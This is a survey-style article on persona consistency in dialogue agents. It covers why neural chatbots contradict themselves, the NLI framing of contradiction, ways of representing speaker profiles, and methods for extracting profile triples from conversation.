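# Persona consistency in dialogue agents: extracting profile statements from conversation and avoiding contradiction

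## Personas, profile statements and contradictions

A dialogue agent is a program that converses with people in ordinary language. Persona consistency is the degree to which the agent gives the same account of itself from one turn to the next, with the same job and pets, for example. Inconsistency became noticeable around 2015, when researchers began to train neural networks on large collections of conversation instead of writing rules by hand. In *A Neural Conversational Model*, Vinyals and Le (2015) trained a network on film subtitles. It answered "i'm a lawyer" to "what is your job?" and "i'm a doctor" to the next question, "what do you do?"

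The network could follow a question well enough. In another conversation it said its name was Julia, then gave a date of birth and a sex to match. It answered "i'm a leader" whether asked if it was "a leader or a follower" or "a follower or a leader". It failed when a question was reworded. Neural networks are not the only systems with this fault. Vinyals and Le asked CleverBot, a popular chatbot that they describe as rule-based, the same two questions about work, and it answered "I work in mental health" and then "I have no job".

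### Where the contradiction comes from

Vinyals and Le trained their network only to predict the next utterance (what one speaker says in one turn of a conversation) from what came before. The training set held 62 million sentences of subtitles. The files did not mark who was speaking, so the researchers treated each line as if a new character spoke it. Each training example paired one line with the next, and no example included what the same character had said earlier in the film.

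A network trained this way learns how probable each possible reply is, given the preceding text, and produces a likely one. In the training data, thousands of characters answer questions about their work. If "lawyer" is a likely reply to one wording of the question and "doctor" to the other, the network produces both, and nothing in it connects the two answers. Vinyals and Le called this "expected" given such a simple model and dataset. They also thought the lack of a coherent personality would make it hard for the system to pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone.

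*A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2016) described the most likely reply as in effect a "consensus response" of the people in the training data. It gave the example of a network trained on 25 million snippets of Twitter conversation. The network answered Los Angeles, Madrid or England, depending on whether it was asked where it lived, in which city or in which country. It gave its age as 16 when asked "How old are you?" and 18 when asked "What's your age?". *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (Zhang, Dinan and colleagues, 2018) similarly attributed such inconsistency to a model being "averaged over many different speakers", and added that these models had no explicit long-term memory.

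A current large language model (LLM), the kind of network behind today's chat assistants, reads the conversation so far before each reply, so it can use an earlier "i'm a lawyer". But it still lacks any fact about itself that nobody has yet written down. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, explain this with the game of 20 questions, where one player thinks of an object and the other guesses it by asking yes/no questions. An LLM in the first role generates each answer to fit the earlier ones without settling on an object, so a whole set of objects remains possible at any point. If the guesser gives up, asks for the object, and then regenerates that last reply, the LLM will sometimes name a different object that also fits the earlier answers.

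*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) turns the observation into a proof that an agent with no private memory cannot guarantee both that the conversation leaves its secret undetermined and that its replies follow one fixed secret. Let *H* be the public conversation so far and *x* the player's next question. The agent draws its reply from a distribution π(· | *H*, *x*), which depends only on *H* and *x*. Suppose that two secrets, *s* and *s′*, both fit *H* but require different answers to *x*. The distribution is the same whichever secret is the "true" one, so it cannot match both answers.

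They then tested the point on four open-weight models, with 50 games for each combination of model, task and method. After four turns they copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch they asked for the secret, and in each of the others they asked whether it was a particular candidate. A model passed only if it confirmed the secret it had revealed and rejected the alternatives. Without added memory, the models passed 2 to 12% of Hangman games. In a second task the model played a patient with an undisclosed illness, which is close to having a persona, and passed 2 to 26% of games. Four existing memory systems, which store and retrieve material from the conversation, did no better on Hangman (0 to 14%). A private notepad that the model rewrote at every turn raised the Hangman pass rate to between 76 and 100%, but results on the patient task varied widely, from 18 to 96%.

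Facts about a persona, unlike the word in Hangman, need not be secret, so a designer can keep an agent consistent about its dogs by writing "I have two dogs" where the model will read it before every reply. The proof also allows for facts that training has already settled. A model that always gives the same name and maker needs no note, because there is no second candidate answer.

How far training fixes a model's persona is less clear. One account comes from *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), written at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It proposes that training on text gives an LLM a distribution over many characters, real and fictional. Later training on examples of good assistant behaviour works like evidence, raising the weight of characters who would have given those replies and lowering the weight of the rest. The result is still a distribution,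 which the conversation shifts further, and the paper explicitly does not claim that a model has a single coherent persona across contexts. One of its examples is a Claude model that was running a vending-machine business and wrote to a customer that it would deliver "in person", in a blazer and tie. On this view, the averaging that Zhang and colleagues described still happens, but over a much narrower range of characters.

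*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that off-the-shelf LLMs drifted from their assigned personas and contradicted earlier statements, even when the prompt reminded them to stay in role. In the interrogation tests of *PICon* (2026), no group of persona agents was as consistent overall as the human baseline.

### The agent's persona and the user's

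Li and colleagues defined a persona as the character that an artificial agent "plays or performs" in conversation, including background facts, use of language and style of interaction. Later work on consistency mostly treats a persona as the set of traits and facts that a speaker in a dialogue should have, which is easier to write down. Zhang and colleagues encoded it as a profile of several sentences of at most 15 words each, such as "I am a vegetarian" and "My father used to work for Ford". This format is better suited to describing jobs and pets than a manner of speaking. Each sentence in the profile is a profile statement, which ascribes one trait or fact to a speaker. Many papers call these "persona sentences".

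A dialogue system may hold two personas at once, its own and the user's, and they are easy to confuse. In *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs*, Tseng, Huang and colleagues (2024) divide the literature into role-playing, where the model acts as a character, and personalization, where it adapts its replies to the user's persona. Zhang and colleagues had already tested their models with no persona, with the model's own, with the partner's, and with both. *AI YOU Town* (2026) combines continuous modelling of the user with a long-term memory meant to keep the persona stable.

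A speaker might say "I walk my two greyhounds before my shift at the hospital". If the speaker is a user, it may help for an assistant to remember the dogs and ask about them next week, but it should not claim them as its own. If the speaker is an agent playing a character, its later statements must be consistent with the remark, so it must not say ten turns later that it has no pets.

Agent and user personas also differ in where their facts come from. A designer can write an agent's persona in advance, which makes it true by definition. A user's persona has to come from what the user happens to reveal, and *AI YOU Town* describes these signals as sparse and noisy. A user's persona can therefore be wrong from the start, and it can also go out of date.

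### Entailment, neutral, contradiction

Researchers borrowed a task from the study of language understanding, natural language inference (NLI), to decide whether a remark supports a profile statement. The task is to label the relation between two texts, a premise and a hypothesis. The label is entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if it conflicts with the premise, and neutral if it does neither.

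Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, explained this in plain words to the crowdworkers who wrote their data. Each worker saw the caption of a photo and wrote one caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For two dogs running through a field, the instructions gave animals outdoors as an example of a true caption, puppies running to catch a stick as one that might be true, and pets sitting on a couch as a false one, because the dogs cannot be running and sitting at once.

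If the premise is a speaker's remark that they have two greyhounds and work at a hospital, the hypothesis "I have two dogs" is labeled entailment and "I have no pets" is labeled contradiction. "I am a nurse" is labeled neutral, because the speaker could have another hospital job, such as surgeon, porter or cook.

Inferring "I have two dogs" from "I walk my two greyhounds" is not strict deduction, because the reader has to know what a greyhound is. The standard definition of textual entailment assumes this kind of ordinary background knowledge. According to the guidelines for the *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011), run by NIST, the US standards institute, a text entails a hypothesis if a human reading the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. The relation is also directional. The greyhound remark supports "I have two dogs", but not the reverse,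 because "I have two dogs" leaves the breed open.

Two texts also have to be about the same thing to contradict each other. Bowman and colleagues give the example of one sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific and another about a boat sinking in the Atlantic, which conflict only if they describe the same boat. They resolved the ambiguity by treating both sentences as captions for a single photo. In conversation, the word "I" largely identifies the person being described, as long as the system tracks who is speaking. But "I" does not specify a date, and someone who truthfully said they had no pets in January may have two greyhounds by June.

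People do not always agree on the labels either. Bowman and colleagues collected five judgments on each of about 57,000 pairs. At least three of the five agreed in 98% of cases, but all five agreed in only 58%. Agreement corrected for chance (Fleiss' κ, where 1 is perfect) was 0.77 for contradiction and 0.60 for neutral. Most of the disagreement seems to be about what a text leaves open. This problem often arises with profile statements. For example, people may disagree about whether walking two greyhounds before work entails "I like dogs" or only makes it probable.

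### Two kinds of error

*Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (Welleck, Weston and colleagues, 2018) starts with the example of an agent that says it is a lawyer and later says it is a doctor. The paper treats consistency as a natural language inference (NLI) problem and provides a dataset of labelled sentence pairs for training. It distinguishes self-contradiction, where an agent's utterance contradicts one of its own earlier utterances, from persona contradiction, where the utterance contradicts one or more of the profile statements that make up its persona.

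Persona contradiction and self-contradiction can occur independently. Suppose an agent's profile contains "I am a nurse" and does not mention animals. If the agent claims throughout to be a teacher, it contradicts its persona but not itself. If it talks about its greyhounds and later denies having pets, it contradicts itself but not its profile. The 2015 network had no profile, so it could make only the second kind of error. Abdulhai and colleagues measure much the same pair under newer names. Prompt-to-line consistency compares each utterance with the persona in the prompt, and line-to-line consistency compares it with each earlier utterance.

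Welleck and colleagues use a broader definition of contradiction than the logical one. It covers "I have a dog" and "I do not have a dog", but also any two utterances that the same persona would be unlikely to produce. Their examples include looking forward to a basketball game and disliking sporting events, as well as "i'm a lawyer" and "i'm a doctor", although a person can be both. By the same rule, the greyhound remark would conflict with "I can't stand dogs", even though people do walk dogs out of duty.

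The wider definition is useful because listeners notice such pairs whether or not they are logical contradictions. Welleck and colleagues call inconsistencies "jarring" even when they are rare and each utterance is plausible. But the wider definition also makes the label depend on someone's sense of what people are usually like. This is a small problem for an invented character, because the designer can avoid odd combinations of traits. It is riskier for a user, because real people have many odd combinations, and a system that treats one as an error may discard something true.

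The method also covers fewer contradictions than the definition does. To use an NLI model, Welleck and colleagues assume that every contradiction lies in a single pair of sentences, either two utterances or an utterance and a profile statement. Some contradictions, however, only arise from three or more sentences together. Any two of "I have two pets", "I own two greyhounds" and "I have a cat" are compatible, but all three contradict each other because the speaker would have at least three pets.

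To avoid both errors, an agent must do more than detect bad pairs. Its builders must first choose whether to represent a trait as a sentence or as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (I, have_pet, dog). The system then has to extract traits from the conversation, for example by turning the greyhound remark into "I have two dogs", and check each one against the conversation to exclude unsupported statements such as "I am a nurse". It has to store the traits that pass this check and revise them when the speaker changes jobs or gets a third dog. It must then produce replies that agree with the stored profile, and its builders must test whether they do.

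## Ways to represent a speaker's traits

Someone who says "I walk my two greyhounds before my shift at the hospital" has told you how many dogs they walk, the breed, where they work, and that the walk comes before work. A dialogue system has to store this information, and most representations lose some of it. Researchers have used learned vectors, free-form sentences, attribute-value pairs, triples, graphs of commonsense relations and, more recently, whole backstories in an LLM's prompt. These representations differ in whether a person can read and edit them, whether a program can check them for contradictions, how much detail they keep, and whether they record when a fact was true.

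### Learned speaker vectors

Li and colleagues represented each speaker with a vector, a list of numbers that the network learns during training, instead of storing explicit facts. The greyhound speaker's vector might be (0.12, −0.87, 0.33, …). They trained the network on 24.7 million three-turn Twitter exchanges, with replies from 74,003 users. At each word of a reply, an ordinary network of the time combined its previous state *h*ₜ₋₁ with a vector *e*ₜ for the current word. Li and colleagues added the speaker's vector *v*ᵢ as a third input, so the same question could get different answers for different speakers.

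The network learned a vector for each user from what they wrote, without labels for age, job or home town. Training adjusted a user's vector whenever the network predicted that user's words badly, and users who wrote alike ended up with similar vectors. This lets the network fill in details a user never gave. If one British-sounding user has said they live in the UK, the network becomes more likely to give the same answer for another British-sounding user who never mentioned it. A vector can also capture dialect and tone, which a list of profile facts leaves out.

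The vectors cut perplexity from 47.2 to 42.2. Lower perplexity means that a model gives the real next words a higher probability. Human judges compared pairs of answers that should agree, such as a country and a city, and found the new model more consistent in 56.7% of cases, excluding ties. It still contradicted itself. For one user, it gave its major as business, then answered "psychology" when asked what it had studied in college.

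No single number in the vector represents the speaker's dogs, so a designer cannot look up that fact or correct it when the speaker gets a third dog. A program also cannot compare the vector directly with "I have no pets". The vector blends six months of a user's posts without dates. Every user in the dataset had at least 60 conversational turns, and one remark about greyhounds would be far too little to learn a vector from.

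### Profile sentences and Persona-Chat

Zhang and colleagues wanted profiles to contain explicit information instead of variables that are hard to interpret. In their format, the greyhound speaker's profile could be "I have two greyhounds. I walk them before work. I work at a hospital." This profile keeps nearly everything in the speaker's remark, and anyone can edit it.

Persona-Chat is a dataset for training dialogue models on speaker profiles. One group of paid crowdworkers invented 1,155 personas of at least five sentences each, and another group rewrote them. Workers then chatted in pairs, each playing a randomly assigned persona, with instructions to get to know each other. This produced 162,064 utterances in 10,907 dialogues.

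The rewriting was meant to make the task harder. People who act out a profile tend to repeat its words, which lets a model match a reply to a profile by shared words alone. So the software rejected copied words. "My father worked for Ford" could become "My dad worked in the car industry", but could not mention Ford again. The new sentence only had to describe a related characteristic that the same person might have, so "I like basketball" could become "I am a big fan of Michael Jordan". By that rule, "I am a nurse" would be an acceptable rewrite of "I work at a hospital", although working at a hospital does not entail being a nurse.

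Profiles helped the models of 2018 most when the task was to pick the real next reply from 20 candidates. The profile memory network compared the conversation, encoded as a vector *q*, with each profile sentence *p*ᵢ. It turned the similarities into weights *s*ᵢ that sum to 1 and added the weighted sentences to the conversation:

*q*⁺ = *q* + Σ *s*ᵢ*p*ᵢ

When asked about pets, the network would give most weight to the profile sentence about greyhounds. It picked the right reply 31.8% of the time without a profile, 50.9% with the original profile and 35.4% with the rewritten one, so most of the gain depended on words that the original profile shared with the dialogue.

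Among models that generated their own replies, a version of the memory network improved, with perplexity falling from 38.1 to 34.5. A simpler network, which was given the profile followed by the conversation, got worse, with a perplexity of 40.5.

Crowdworkers also chatted with the models and rated them from 1 to 5. Giving the best model a profile raised its consistency score only from 3.36 to 3.44, a negligible change given that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.3. Human partners scored 4.36 for consistency. The model's engagingness score fell from 3.88 to 3.50. The profile did show clearly in the conversation. When raters had to pick the model's profile from two, they were right 81% of the time, compared with 59% for a model without a profile.

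### Attributes and triples

Two sentences can express the same fact in different words, so a program needs a model of meaning to compare them. Structured forms are meant to avoid this need by limiting what a profile can contain.

Song, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Profile Consistency Identification for Open-domain Dialogue Agents*, used attribute-value pairs, which they describe as ubiquitous in real dialogue systems. Their dataset, KvPI, holds 118,540 exchanges from the Chinese social network Weibo, each with a profile such as {gender: female, location: Beijing, constellation: Aquarius}. A speaker who has two greyhounds and works at a hospital could be represented as {pets: two greyhounds, workplace: hospital}, but only if the system's designer had created those two keys. KvPI's only keys are gender, location and star sign, so its profiles could not record anything in the greyhound remark.

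Two such profiles are easy to compare key by key. Comparing a profile with a reply is harder because the reply is in ordinary language. If an agent's location is Beijing, the reply "I also hope to visit Beijing one day" contains the right value but contradicts the profile. "I'll show you around Tsinghua University" is consistent with the profile even though it doesn't mention Beijing. Song and colleagues therefore used human labels to train a model based on the language model BERT. Their model encoded the key-value structure explicitly and reached 91.7% accuracy, compared with 88.0% for plain BERT.

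The pairs have no dates, so an outdated location looks the same as a false one. This causes trouble even in KvPI, which has only three attributes. About two thirds of its contradictions came from real users whose posts conflicted with their own profiles. Song and colleagues suggest that some of these users had forgotten to update their profiles, while others meant to present themselves differently.

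Triples are more flexible because they also name the relation. In the scheme of Welleck and colleagues, the greyhound speaker's profile becomes (I, have_pet, 2 dog) and (I, employed_by_general, hospital). Annotators gave each Persona-Chat profile sentence one triple for its main fact, choosing the relation from a fixed list of about 60 and optionally adding a number for quantities. The list suits small talk; according to *Extracting and Inferring Personal Attributes from Dialogue* (2021), its largest groups of relations cover what people have, what their favourites are and what they like. No relation covers doing one thing before another, so the triples leave out the walk before the shift.

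A program can use rules to find contradictions between triples, and Welleck and colleagues used such rules to label training pairs. Under one rule, "have" contradicts "not have" when the last part of both triples is the same, so (I, have_pet, dog) conflicts with (I, not_have, dog). To detect that "I have no pets" also contradicts the first triple, the program needs the information that a dog is a pet. Similarly, if an annotator types in "greyhound", the triple no longer matches one with "dog".

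Another rule lists relations that allow only one value. The list includes has_profession, so nurse and surgeon conflict, but not have_pet, since a dog owner may also have a cat. It also includes previous_profession, although many people have had more than one earlier job. That relation is one of the few that record time. It separates a past job from a present one, but the scheme has no equivalent for a pet that has died.

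When Welleck and colleagues gave a model the correct triples instead of the sentences, its accuracy at labelling pairs rose from 92.45% to 99.69%. Since the labels came from the triples, this mostly shows that a model can relearn the labelling rules. The hard part is extracting the right triple from a remark.

### A graph of what people are usually like

*PeaCoK* (2023) also uses triples, but they describe kinds of people. For example, a waiter has the routine "get tips from customers". The triples form a graph with five relations: characteristics, routines or habits, goals or plans, experiences, and relationships with others. *PeaCoK* took 3,800 personas from an existing commonsense graph and collected possible attributes from that graph and from language models. Two crowdworkers then judged each attribute, and a language model decided when they disagreed. The finished graph contains 102,097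 facts.

For the greyhound speaker, a system would look up something like "I am a dog owner" and might find a routine of daily walks, a goal of training the dog and an experience of choosing a puppy. These relations also give a rough sense of time, since experiences are in the past and goals are in the future. But the results are guesses based on a typical dog owner, and this speaker may have adopted both greyhounds as adults rather than chosen a puppy.

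Guesses of this kind can still help a model connect differently worded statements. The researchers added five facts from the graph to each profile for P²Bot, a dialogue model developed on Persona-Chat. Its accuracy at picking the real reply from 20 candidates rose from 68.8% to 75.7% with the rewritten profiles, but only from 82.2% to 83.3% with the originals, where shared words already helped. Two experts from the research group, who did not know which model had produced each reply, judged the expanded version more consistent with the conversation in 54.0% of comparisons and less consistent in 22.5%.

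A designer can adopt unstated details for an invented character, but in a real user's profile they are unsupported claims. For example, if a user says only that they work in a hospital, the profile could easily list them as a nurse.

### Backstories for large language models

An LLM can read any of these text forms without special training. A designer puts the profile at the start of the prompt, a step that made the simpler network of 2018 worse. *PICon* offers some evidence that prompting now works better than fine-tuning, which trains the persona into the model. Of its eight groups of persona agents, the three most consistent used prompts or retrieved text, and the two least consistent used fine-tuned models. However, all the prompted systems ran on the same Gemini model, so part of the gap may come from the underlying models.

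Prompts can also hold much more than five sentences. A backstory for the greyhound speaker might begin, "I adopted my first greyhound the winter I started at the hospital. Now there are two, and they get their walk before every shift." This preserves the fact that the walk comes before work and gives the speaker a voice, but it also adds details the speaker never mentioned, namely the adoption and the winter.

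Some projects build backstories from real survey answers. *ValueSim* (2025) prompts a model to turn survey data into a second-person narrative that includes every data point. *Pay What LLM Wants* (2025) presents the same 65 survey answers either as a list or as a life story. Other projects have a model invent the life. In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025), a model answers oral-history questions one by one, starting with "tell me the story of your life", and has all its earlier answers in context for each new one. *Anamnesis* (2026) uses similar interviews, then asks a model multiple-choice questions to identify the invented person's demographic groups. *MetaPersona* (2026) expands a short description into a first-person account of a working life.

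Structured profiles also remain common. *Using AI for User Representation* (2025) analysed 83 prompts for generating personas. Of those that required a structured format, half specified JSON, which stores data as named fields and values. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) describes collections of up to millions of personas, with 22 traits each in one example. *PersonaFactory* (2026) contains 743,010 personas in JSON. Besides the usual age, job and hobbies, it includes style information, such as a sample message, which restores some of the manner of speaking that profile sentences left out.

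In *DeepPersona*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) created the most detailed profiles. They extracted a tree of 8,496 human attributes from conversations with chatbots. Their program picks attributes one at a time, and an LLM gives each a value that fits the profile so far. They say each profile has hundreds of attributes and about a megabyte of text. But when they had another LLM count the explicit attributes, it found an average of 51 per persona, compared with 39 for OpenCharacter and 4 for PersonaHub, two earlier collections.

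Researchers disagree about whether such detail makes a persona more accurate. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, generated about a million personas in four tiers of increasing detail. The first tier had only census fields such as age, sex, race and state. The second added objective fields such as income, the third added subjective ones such as political affiliation, and the fourth used free-form descriptions. The more of the persona an LLM had written, the further simulated US election results moved from the real ones. In one simulation of the 2024 election using the free-form descriptions, the Democrats won every state.

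Wang and colleagues, by contrast, report that their detailed personas narrowed the gap between simulated and real survey answers by 31.7%. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) is subtitled "More Detailed and Realistic Persona Profile Is All You Need". The source of the detail may explain much of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues drew age, occupation and location from fixed tables because LLMs tend to default to the majority culture and an optimistic tone. An LLM that invents the details freely can write a profile of the same consensus speaker that Li and colleagues noticed in replies in 2016. Each invented detail also adds a statement that a dialogue agent could later contradict.

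The format of a written profile seems to matter less than having one. In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) had LLMs play users known only from one chat. Each LLM described its personality in a questionnaire and then responded to situations in character, and the researchers correlated the two. With the raw chat as the persona, four models scored between 0.74 and 0.88 on one dataset. When the persona was a summary of the chat, written as free text, fields or both, the four models' scores lay within 0.06 of each other, and the weakest rose to 0.88. None of the summary formats was best throughout. The test covered traits such as assertiveness, so it does not show which format best preserves a fact like owning two dogs.

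### Comparing and combining the forms

| Form | Can a person read and edit it? | Can a program check it for contradictions? | How much detail survives? | Does it record when a fact held? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker vector | No | Only by testing the replies | Style and general background, no definite facts | No |
| Profile sentences | Yes | With an NLI model | Most of what the speaker said | Only if the sentence says so |
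| Attribute-value pairs | Yes | Key by key between profiles; replies need a trained model | Only what has a key | Only if there is a key for it |
| Triples | Yes, with the list of relations at hand | By rule, once the text is in triples | The main fact of each sentence | Barely |
| Commonsense graph | Yes, but it describes types of people | Poorly, because its facts are only likely | Adds typical details to the speaker's own | Roughly: past, present or future |
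| Backstory | Easy to read; an edit may affect several passages | With an NLI model or an LLM judge | Most, along with invented detail | If the writer includes dates |

The time column is the weakest, and some recent work addresses it. The prompt in *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025) specifies a dated list of events, each labeled "short-term" or "long-term". Short-term covers daily matters such as a meal, and long-term covers facts that should hold for at least a year. The greyhounds would be long-term, and this morning's walk would be short-term.

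*ChronoDossier* (Sturgill and Choi, 2026) represents each persona in several forms. Sturgill and Choi had language models use dated timelines to write 311 dossiers about invented people, each 1,000 to 10,000 words long. Each dossier comes with a short card of facts and separate sections labeled by topic and period. The period labels make it possible to record, without contradiction, that a speaker had no pets in January and two greyhounds in June.

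A long dossier helps only if the relevant part is in the model's prompt. GPT-5.1 passed 92% of test questions with the whole dossier in the prompt, but 83% with three retrieved excerpts of at most 550 characters each. The loss was greatest for the longest dossiers. Retrieval usually found a relevant section, but the excerpt often cut off the needed fact. Supplying whole sections removed most of the extra loss on long dossiers.

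Sturgill and Choi also tried converting the retrieved sections into structured records that list the current and earlier values of each fact. The open model Gemma was 4 points less accurate with these records than with the original prose, though the drop was within the margin of error on one of two tests. Structured records may still be worth keeping for the people and programs that correct a profile, while the model reads the prose.

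## Extracting and generating profile statements from conversation

Persona extraction turns a speaker's utterances into profile statements or triples. Assistants use it to learn about their users, and an agent can use it to track details it makes up about its own character during a chat.

For each utterance, an extractor has to decide whether it reveals anything about a person, whom it describes, and how to word the result. "Hello, how are you doing tonight?" reveals nothing. "My son is afraid of talking to others" describes the speaker's son, and the only thing it reveals about the speaker is that they have a son. "I walk my two greyhounds before my shift at the hospital" describes the speaker, and the extractor can either copy "two greyhounds" or write "I have two dogs", which uses a word the speaker didn't say.

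### Facts in the words and facts inferred from them

*Extracting and Inferring Personal Attributes from Dialogue* turns this difference into two tasks. In the extraction task, the subject and object of the triple both appear word for word in the sentence. For example, "I work as a receptionist in my day job" gives (I, has_profession, receptionist). In the inference task, at least one is missing from the sentence. For example, "I am in the 99th height percentile" gives (I, physical_attribute, tall), and "my ultimate goal would be calling a ball game" gives (I, want_job, umpire).

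The researchers sorted the labelled sentences of Welleck and colleagues in this way and got 28,333 examples for extraction and 30,438 for inference. A system that can only copy words from the sentence would therefore miss about half of the labelled facts. They also checked how the triple's object related to the words in the sentence. ConceptNet, a database of commonsense relations, strongly linked 57% of the objects in the inference set to a word in the sentence, such as "wife" to "married". Synonyms connected 40%, and only 5% involved a step to a more general term, such as from "drum" to "instrument".

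The inference task mixes facts that a sentence entails with facts that are only likely, and a model trained on it learns to produce both. A person in the 99th height percentile is certainly tall, but a speaker who dreams of calling ball games may want to be a sports commentator rather than an umpire.

### Deciding whether there is anything to extract

Early work often looked for particular attributes. In *Listening between the Lines*, Tigunova, Yates and colleagues (2019) trained networks to infer attributes such as profession, age and family status from indirect cues in Reddit discussions, film scripts and crowdsourced dialogues. In *Getting To Know You*, Wu, Madotto and colleagues (2019) instead looked for any of 61 relations in casual conversation and allowed for utterances that contained none.

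Wu and colleagues first needed training data, because Persona-Chat does not record which utterance reveals which profile sentence. They trained an NLI model to match the two. When the model found an entailment between an utterance and a sentence in the speaker's profile, they labeled the utterance with that sentence's triple. For example, "I no longer work at banks" matches "I was a banker", so its label is (I, previous_profession, banker). Training on labels generated by a program is called distant supervision.

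Their extractor works in two stages. The first gives each relation *r* its own score σ(*z*ᵣ) between 0 and 1. The scores do not have to add up to 1, so an utterance can trigger several relations or none at all. The greyhound remark might trigger have_pet and employed_by_general. The second stage takes each triggered relation and writes the subject and object, one word at a time. It chooses each word *w* from a mixture of two distributions:

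*P*(*w*) = *g* · *P*_vocab(*w*) + (1 − *g*) · *P*_copy(*w*)

*P*_vocab covers the words in the network's vocabulary, and *P*_copy covers only the words of the utterance. The network recalculates the weight *g* for each word. When *g* is close to 0, the network copies "greyhounds", and when *g* is close to 1, it can write "dog".

Crowdworkers judged a random sample of 100 test cases and found that 67% of the extracted triples could be inferred from the utterance. Wu and colleagues trained three comparison models on the same data, and the best, which picked from a list of known triples, reached 52%. The labels used to train the extractor scored only 80%.

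Much of the extractor's difficulty was in choosing the relation. Wu and colleagues also measured its F1, which combines precision (the share of outputs that are right) with recall (the share of right answers that the system finds). Against the automatic labels, F1 was 28.7%, and it rose to 46.0% when they supplied the correct relation and the network predicted only the subject and object.

The extractor correctly returned nothing for "Hello, how are you doing tonight?", while two general-purpose extraction tools produced triples such as (you, doing, tonight). It also inferred from "Go work, so my wife can spend it" that the speaker is married. But it incorrectly returned nothing for "I traveled a lot, I even studied abroad", and it extracted (I, like_music, classic rock) from "I like classic cars!"

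### Restricting the output to valid triples

A language model that writes triples as ordinary text can invent a relation or pair a relation with an absurd object. GenRe, the system in *Extracting and Inferring Personal Attributes from Dialogue*, prevents this by limiting which words the model may produce at each point. It uses a small GPT-2 model trained to read a sentence and write its triple, with a marker before each part. After the relation marker, GenRe sets the probability of everything except 39 permitted relations to zero.

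The words GenRe may use for the object depend on the task. In extraction, they must come from the sentence, so the greyhound remark could give (I, have_pet, greyhounds). In inference, they must have followed the same relation in the training data, which permits (I, have_pet, dog) and rules out "dog" as a physical attribute. This restriction also rules out any pet that never followed have_pet in the training data, and it caps recall on the inference task at 75.7%. GenRe can't record that there are two dogs in either task, because the researchers removed numbers from the triples.

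GPT-2 often ranked the correct triple below an incorrect one. On the extraction task, its top answer found 41.0% of the correct triples, while its top ten contained 59.9%. To re-rank the ten candidates, the researchers labelled each as right or wrong and trained a BERT model to distinguish them. BERT processes the whole candidate at once, so it can use the object to assess the relation, whereas GPT-2 generates the relation before the object.

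| System | F1, extraction | F1, inference |
|---|---|---|
| GenRe | 59.2 | 39.2 |
| GenRe without restricted output | 46.2 | 31.4 |
| GenRe without re-ranking | 51.0 | 25.9 |
| Best other system tested | 55.5 | 34.1 |

Restricting the output helped most with extraction, where there are only a dozen or so words in a sentence to choose from. Re-ranking helped most with inference, where many more objects remain possible. The scores probably understate how often GenRe is right, because annotators recorded only one triple per sentence. If they had labelled the greyhound remark with a triple about the dogs, a correct triple about the hospital would count as an error.

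### Telling close relations apart

Many of GenRe's errors on the extraction task were confusions between similar relations. Of 149 test sentences labelled have_pet, it predicted have_pet for 88, have_family for 18 and like_animal for 12. Of 274 labelled has_profession, it predicted employed_by_general for 30 and want_job for 17. Some of these mistakes do little harm, since most dog owners like dogs. But a profile that confuses has_profession with want_job would list someone who hopes to become a nurse as already being one.

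Telling likes from dislikes is harder still, because sentences with opposite meanings can differ by a single word. *PAED* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem in both the training data and the training method.

The existing labels missed many distinctions. Welleck and colleagues' dataset put most negative expressions, such as "never" and "don't have", under a single relation called "other". It also labeled some utterances with facts they did not contain. For example, "I usually play with my cat" was matched to the profile sentence "I have 1 cat and I dislike dogs", so it received the triple (I, dislike, dogs) as well as the one about the cat.

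Zhu and colleagues had 1,896 profile sentences relabelled by hand, with new relations such as never_do and have_no. They also required both classifiers to find an entailment before matching a triple to an utterance, whereas Wu and colleagues had accepted a match if either one did. The resulting dataset, PersonaExt, has 35,078 utterances and 105 relations. Two graduate students checked 150 utterances from each dataset and rated the relation as specific enough in 83% of cases for PersonaExt, compared with 54% for Wu and colleagues' data.

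The training method uses hard negatives, which are false examples that closely resemble true ones. To find them, the researchers needed to measure how similar two relations are. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each utterance into a probability distribution and then reconstructs the utterance from it. The network also receives the relation as input, so it gives each relation its own distribution, with a mean *m* and a variance *v* in each dimension. The distance from relation *i* to relation *j* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their distributions:

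*D*(*i*‖*j*) = ½ Σ [ log(*v*ⱼ/*v*ᵢ) − 1 + *v*ᵢ/*v*ⱼ + (*m*ⱼ − *m*ᵢ)²/*v*ⱼ ]

The sum runs over the dimensions. The distance is 0 when two relations have the same distribution and grows as their means move apart.

Suppose the true example is "I enjoy playing with cats" with the triple (I, like_animal, cats). The program finds the nearest relations, which include like_sport, and picks an utterance from each, such as "I enjoy playing basketball". It then pairs the basketball sentence with the cat triple to make a false example. The extractor learns to score the true and false pairs as differently as possible, while also learning to write the correct triple. If a dislike relation is among the nearest, a false example could pair "I can't stand dogs" with (I, like_animal, dogs). The sentence and the triple share a subject and a topic, so the extractor has to learn from the words that express the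 attitude.

Zhu and colleagues tested their system on relations for which it had no labelled examples. A GPT-2 model wrote 250 sample sentences for each new relation from the relation's name alone, and the extractor trained on those. With 5 new relations, the system got the whole triple right in 40.0% of cases, compared with 39.0% for the best earlier method. With 10 it scored 28.1% against 26.3%, and with 15, 27.6% against 27.3%. In a separate comparison, adding hard negatives raised scores by 0.6 to 1.7 points.

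These gains are small, but the published examples show the intended effect. Given "I hate the beach because it will ruin my blond hair", the earlier method produced (I, like_general, blond), while PAED produced (I, dislike_general, beach).

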